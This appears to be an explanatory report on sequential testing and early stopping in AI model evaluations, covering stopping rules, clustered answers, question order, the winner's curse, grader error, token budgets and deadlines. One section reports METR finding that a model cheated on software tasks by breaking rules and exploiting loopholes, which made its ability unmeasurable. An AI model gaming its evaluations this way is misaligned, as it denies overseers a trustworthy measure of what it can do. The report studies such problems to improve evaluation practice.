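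One way to choose beta is to weigh how bad each kind of error is, as Wald and Wolfowitz did in their proof. If a wrong pass is 100 times as bad as a wrong fail, and the model is as likely to be intolerable as tolerable before testing, passing it is worthwhile only when the results are at least 100 times as probable at the tolerable rate. That takes 509 clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also bases its standard of evidence on how much worse a wrong pass is than a delay, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 it requires 915 trials for a rate of 1%. The number is higher because the paper compares 1% with 0.5% instead of 0.1%, and a clean trial distinguishes less well between rates that are closer together. For rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the paper requires 9,204 and 92,097 trials.

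The number of trials needed also depends on the odds, before testing, that the model is intolerable. If only one model in ten is intolerable, the results need to favour the tolerable rate by a factor of 11 instead of 100. A developer who trusts the model will therefore ask for less testing than a regulator who does not. They can avoid this dispute by agreeing on a maximum beta instead.

### What to write down before the first trial

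As with shells, the evaluator has to fix the rule before seeing any results. For a model, the written record should include:

- **The tolerable and intolerable rates, and who chose them.** *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, argues that the acceptable failure rate is a decision for a public authority, because engineering alone cannot determine it. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test with no errors in 20 cases gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the error rate. That was enough for a pass only because the test had a tolerance of 20%, set in advance.
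- **The two error rates.** If the limit on the failure rate itself comes from earlier data, its uncertainty needs a share of the allowance. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for testing changes to AI agents, adds the two, so 4% for the test and 1% for the estimated limit make a total of 5%.
- **What counts as a trial.** This includes where the prompts come from, since unrepresentative prompts measure the wrong rate, as well as their order, the model's settings and what happens to a run that crashes.
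- **What counts as a failure, and who or what decides.** If an automatic grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, a model with a true rate of 0.1% appears to fail about 0.6% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows that such false alarms make a test more likely to withhold a pass from an acceptable model. If the grader misses a fifth of real failures, a model with a 1% rate has a 7% chance of 326 trials that look clean. The evaluator should measure both kinds of grading error beforehand.
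- **The stopping points, the maximum number of trials and the verdict at the maximum.** In the adjusted test, these are the two lines on the card.
- **Whether a developer may submit a failed model again.** If an intolerable model has a 5% chance of passing each time, three attempts without any improvement give it a 14% chance.

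## When does early stopping mislead evaluators of AI models?

An evaluator can choose a stopping rule before the first trial and still reach the wrong verdict, because the rule's error rates depend on assumptions about the trials. If an assumption is false, the rule may end the test just when the results are most misleading. The best-known mistake is to check the results repeatedly with an ordinary significance test. Adjusted limits correct that mistake, but they do not help if the trials depend on each other or if the score measures the wrong thing.

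### Ten answers to the same question

Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions ten times each and collects 2,000 answers. As the simulation of optstop showed, the evaluator learns less about the model's performance on new questions from repeats than from additional questions. The difference depends on the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which measures how alike the answers to one question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given question.

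With $m$ answers to each question, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses it to calculate an effective sample size from the $n$ answers:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 answers are equivalent to only about 364 independent ones. Repeating these 200 questions any number of times would not raise that figure above 400.

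| Correlation | Effective sample size | 95% interval at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1,053 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 364 | ±5.1 points |
| 1 | 200 | ±6.9 points |

If the evaluator treats all 2,000 answers as independent when the correlation is 0.5, an ordinary 5% test of the model's score on questions of this kind rejects a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time.

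Repeating prompts can mislead evaluators more when they test for rare behaviour. Suppose a model always does the dangerous thing on 1% of prompts and never on the others, and the evaluator runs each prompt ten times in a row. Under the rule that passes a model after 327 clean trials, this model passes if none of the first 33 prompts triggers the behaviour, and the probability of that is 72%. With a new prompt for every trial, its chance of passing would be 5%.

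Evaluators can also easily confuse the number of prompts with the number of responses. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. But because the card counted prompts, readers cannot work out the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

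An evaluator can detect dependence between answers by calculating the standard error twice, once from all the answers as if they were independent and once from the average score on each question. If the second figure is much larger, repeated answers to the same question add little, and the second figure is the right one for claims about new questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that models express, quotes a warning from Evan Miller against pooling all the answers. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same reasoning to groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples such groups whole instead of resampling single answers.

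These corrections need many groups, and stopping early can leave too few. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. For a sequential test of a score, the simplest remedy is to update the evidence once per question, using the question's average score across repeated runs.

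### Easy questions first

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy questions followed by 500 hard ones. A model gets 80% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, so its true score is 60%. An evaluator who stops when the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 5 points will stop after about 246 questions, all of them easy, and report a score near 80%. If the questions were in random order, the test would take about 369 questions and give a score near 60%. The test ends sooner with the easy questions first because a score further from 50% takes fewer questions to estimate to the same precision.

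AISI says the main practical requirement for using optstop is asking the questions in random order. Pilditch notes that Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, can shuffle them but does not do so by default.

Shuffling may not be enough when many tasks run at once. Short runs finish first, so if the model tends to solve quick tasks and struggle with slow ones, the early results will overstate its success rate even though the tasks started in random order. The evaluator can avoid this by waiting for each batch to finish before checking the stopping rule. A running score that steadily rises or falls as results arrive is a sign that their order is not random.

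Random order preserves the benchmark's mix of questions, which may differ from the mix that users ask. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on programming but loses by 2 points on everything else. On a benchmark that is half programming, A leads by 4 points. For users whose requests are 10% programming, B is better by 0.8 points. A sequential test on the benchmark would soon stop in favor of A, and running more trials would only strengthen that result.

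Hait distinguishes the mix of questions the evaluator wants to know about from the mix the evaluator samples. The simplest remedy is to draw questions in the proportions of actual use. Otherwise, the evaluator can weight each result by its question type's share of actual use divided by that type's share of the sample. Here, programming results would have a weight of 0.2 and the rest a weight of 1.8. Large weights widen the interval, so the evaluator still needs many results to correct a benchmark that contains very few of the questions that matter.

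### When the model or the grader changes

Pilditch's method requires exchangeability, meaning that the results would be equally probable in any order. This condition fails if, during the test, a developer updates the model or an evaluator improves the prompt or replaces the grader.

Suppose a model has passed all of its first 200 trials when the developer replaces it with a version that does something dangerous 1% of the time. If the evaluator continues the 327-trial test instead of restarting it, the new version passes about 31% of the time rather than 5%, because its predecessor's 200 trials still count.

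Such results would not reveal the change, since every trial may be clean before and after it. The evaluator therefore needs to record the exact model version, prompt and grader for each trial. If someone else hosts the model, it also helps to repeat a small fixed set of questions at intervals and compare the scores. These repeats are only a check and should not count towards the verdict.

If the model or the prompt changes, it is safest to restart the test. If only the grader changes, the evaluator can keep the answers and regrade them all.

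### Hypotheses taken from the results

Wald's test compares two hypotheses that the experimenter fixes in advance. Some recent programs apply it to hypotheses that come from the data. A program can get a more reliable answer from a language model by sampling many answers to the same question and taking the most common one. The sequential version stops sampling when one answer is far enough ahead.

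*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied the SPRT to the two most common answers so far. This used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than collecting 40 responses to each question, with little loss of accuracy on any of its five tests. But if two answers are equally likely, a 5% test of whether the leading answer is really more likely will be wrong about 10% of the time, because either answer may take the lead by chance.

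Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, built a similar program and explained why Wald's guarantee does not hold for it. The program groups responses by their final answer and scores each group by its size and by how highly a separate model rates its members. It then tests whether the leading answer would make up more than half of all responses. If the lead changes, the program discards the evidence and starts a new test on the new leader, so an answer has another opportunity to pass the limit by chance.

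The program also chooses the test's two rates from the first few responses. If the first four are all different, the lower rate is 25%, and the upper rate might be 55%. The slope of this test is about 39%, so the evidence tends to move towards accepting an answer with a true share of 45%, even though that is not a majority. Wald designed the SPRT for checking the evidence after every response, although Singh and Chowdhury also blame this practice.

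Their replacement runs a separate bet on each answer, starting when the answer first appears. Each bet is that the next response will agree with that answer, at odds that are fair if the model gives that answer half the time. To keep the total error probability within $\alpha$, the first answer gets 1/2 of the allowance, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the $j$-th $1/(j(j+1))$. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many answers appear. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the bet on the first answer must multiply its stake by 20, the second by 60 and the third by 120. A change of leader no longer matters because no bet has to restart.

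In the experiments, the largest bet multiplies the stake by 1.8 after an agreement, so the new method requires at least seven responses even if all of them agree. On 500 mathematics problems with a limit of 24 responses each, it averaged 15.6 responses and got 74.4% of the problems right. The version with Wald's test averaged 13.2 responses and got 74.6% right, so in this case the guarantee required about 2.4 more responses per problem and did not improve accuracy.

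With a limit of 512 responses, the new method certified an answer to 65% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. Only 83.7% of the answers certified by a rival method were correct, but it certified answers to 86% of the problems, probably including more of the hard ones. The guarantee covers only whether the model would give the answer more than half the time, so a model that consistently makes the same mistake will quickly get a certificate for a wrong answer.

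Evaluators make the same kind of mistake if they see a score of 65% after 50 questions and then decide to test whether the model is above 60%. If the results suggest a new hypothesis, evaluators should test it on new questions.

### Why the top score is too high

A benchmark score reflects luck as well as ability, and the model at the top of a ranking has usually had more luck than most. Its score therefore tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. For example, suppose ten models would each solve 79% of a certain kind of task in the long run, and each attempts its own random set of 500. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.8 points above 79% on average. The excess is smaller if they all attempt the same 500 tasks, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects every model's score.

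*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this excess on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random with replacement and ranked the models again. They measured how far the winner's score in each draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, then scaled the average down to allow for the smaller sample.

Their snapshot covered 173 models. The two leaders had scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%, and another 11 models were too close to separate from them. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction of 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

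To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method does not account for developers who train on the tasks or submit many versions, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

Early stopping makes the winner's curse worse because shorter tests are noisier. If the leading models are about equally good, the amount by which the top score overstates the winner's ability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Stopping every model's test after 125 tasks instead of 500 would roughly double that amount.

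The same thing happens when someone tries many prompts or settings for one model and reports the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average than their reference value. Part of that gap reflects real differences between prompts, because the reference is an average over every prompt on the shortlist that gives better prompts only slightly more weight. With two prompts scoring 40% and 30%, for example, the weights are 52.5% and 47.5%.

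Another comparison in the same study isolates the effect of luck better. The best prompt was chosen on half of the questions and scored on the other half, and the result was averaged over ten random splits. The winning prompt's original score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average, although part of the difference may arise because choosing the best prompt from half the questions is less reliable.

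A lead smaller than the likely excess in the winner's score is therefore weak evidence that one model or prompt is better. The most direct remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. When many models are compared, *evalci* tightens the significance threshold according to the number of pairs tested, including pairs that won't be reported.

### Errors that more trials cannot reduce

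A stopping rule tracks random error, which shrinks as trials accumulate. Suppose a grader's mistakes raise a model's score from 50% to 53%. With 400 trials, the 95% interval contains the true score of 50% about 78% of the time. With 10,000 trials it almost never does, because the interval has narrowed around 53%.

Sometimes the evaluator has to decide what the right number means. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By METR's usual rule, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, a run in which the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole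 counts as a failure. R&D World reports what happened to the estimate under each way of treating these runs:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours |
| left out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| as success | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

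Running more trials cannot settle how to score runs in which an agent cheats. If an agent solves 40% of its tasks honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the rest, it scores 40% when cheating counts as failure, 70% when it counts as success, and 57% when the evaluator leaves those runs out. With 10,000 trials, each figure would be precise to within about one point, but the three would still differ. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure tasks done properly, but it can understate ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The evaluator should choose a rule in advance and also report the results under the other two.

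METR's suite also had few long tasks. In May 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Repeating those five a thousand times would show how well a model does on them, but little about how it would do on other tasks of that length.

Faults in the test can also produce consistent but misleading scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 agent transcripts for refusals and faulty tools. A model that refuses a task, or whose tools crash, may get the same zero as one that lacks the skill. A stopping rule would count a long series of such zeros as strong evidence of inability, so the evaluator needs to read some of the transcripts before accepting the result.

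### Runs that end too soon

In tests of agents, evaluators usually also limit how many tokens the agent may use on each task. This is another kind of early stopping, which ends a single run instead of the whole evaluation. AISI found that fixed token budgets can lead evaluators to substantially underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI tested models on seven benchmarks and that larger token budgets raised success rates by up to 25%. The gains were particularly large in cybersecurity and software. Tasks that take human experts longer also took the models more tokens, so a limit that hardly affects short tasks may prevent success on long ones. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security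 company Irregular, likewise concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' abilities in cybersecurity.

A tight token limit can make a sequential test stop early with a misleading result. Suppose a task takes an agent three million tokens and the evaluator allows one million, so every run fails. An SPRT that distinguishes success rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, with 5% error rates, then concludes after only 48 runs that the agent is below the threshold. That conclusion is correct for the agent with one million tokens, but an evaluator who set a higher token limit could get a very different result.

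If a large share of runs end at the token limit, the limit may be too low. The evaluator can check by rerunning a random sample of those runs with more tokens and seeing whether many succeed. Reporting success rates at several token limits is more informative than reporting a single score.

With a fixed token budget, longer runs mean fewer runs. An evaluator with 200 million tokens can do 200 runs of one million or 40 runs of five million. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 7 percentage points with 200 runs and 15 with 40. The 40 long runs are still the better choice if the aim is to learn what the agent can do with five million tokens. AISI presents optstop partly as a way to free up tokens for such runs, by running fewer trials where the score is already precise.

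### Stopping under a deadline

AISI observes that evaluations are getting longer while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. An evaluator with a reporting deadline will stop when it arrives, with or without a formal stopping rule.

A stopping rule shows how much certainty an evaluator loses by stopping early. Suppose the deadline arrives after 200 trials without a failure in the test that needs 327. The evaluator cannot pass the model, but can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1.5%, when the aim was to exclude rates of 1% or more. If the report stated only "no failures observed", readers would not know that the test had fallen short of its aim. optstop also records the reason for every stopping decision, so another person can check whether the evaluation ended because the score was precise enough or because it had used up its planned trials.

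An evaluator in a hurry can also make the rule easier to satisfy before the test begins. Raising the intolerable failure rate from 1% to 2% cuts the minimum number of failure-free trials from 299 to 149. Lowering the token limit or choosing whichever benchmark is ready also saves time. The report can still state error rates of 5%, and readers may trust it more than an informal judgement, even if the test measured the wrong thing.

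Ling and colleagues point out that testing in stages can take more time, so a sequential test may not suit a deadline. If the evaluator can afford all the trials and run them at once overnight, a fixed-sample test is simpler and finishes at a known time. A sequential test is more useful when trials are expensive, and it needs a maximum length that fits the deadline.

These objections are reasons to spend some of the available time on the measure itself. They don't justify stopping by instinct, which does nothing to improve a bad measure and also leaves the error rates unknown. Narrowing an interval from plus or minus 5 points to 3 takes nearly three times as many trials. If nobody has yet checked why the model failed, reading a few dozen transcripts may be a better use of the last day before a deadline.
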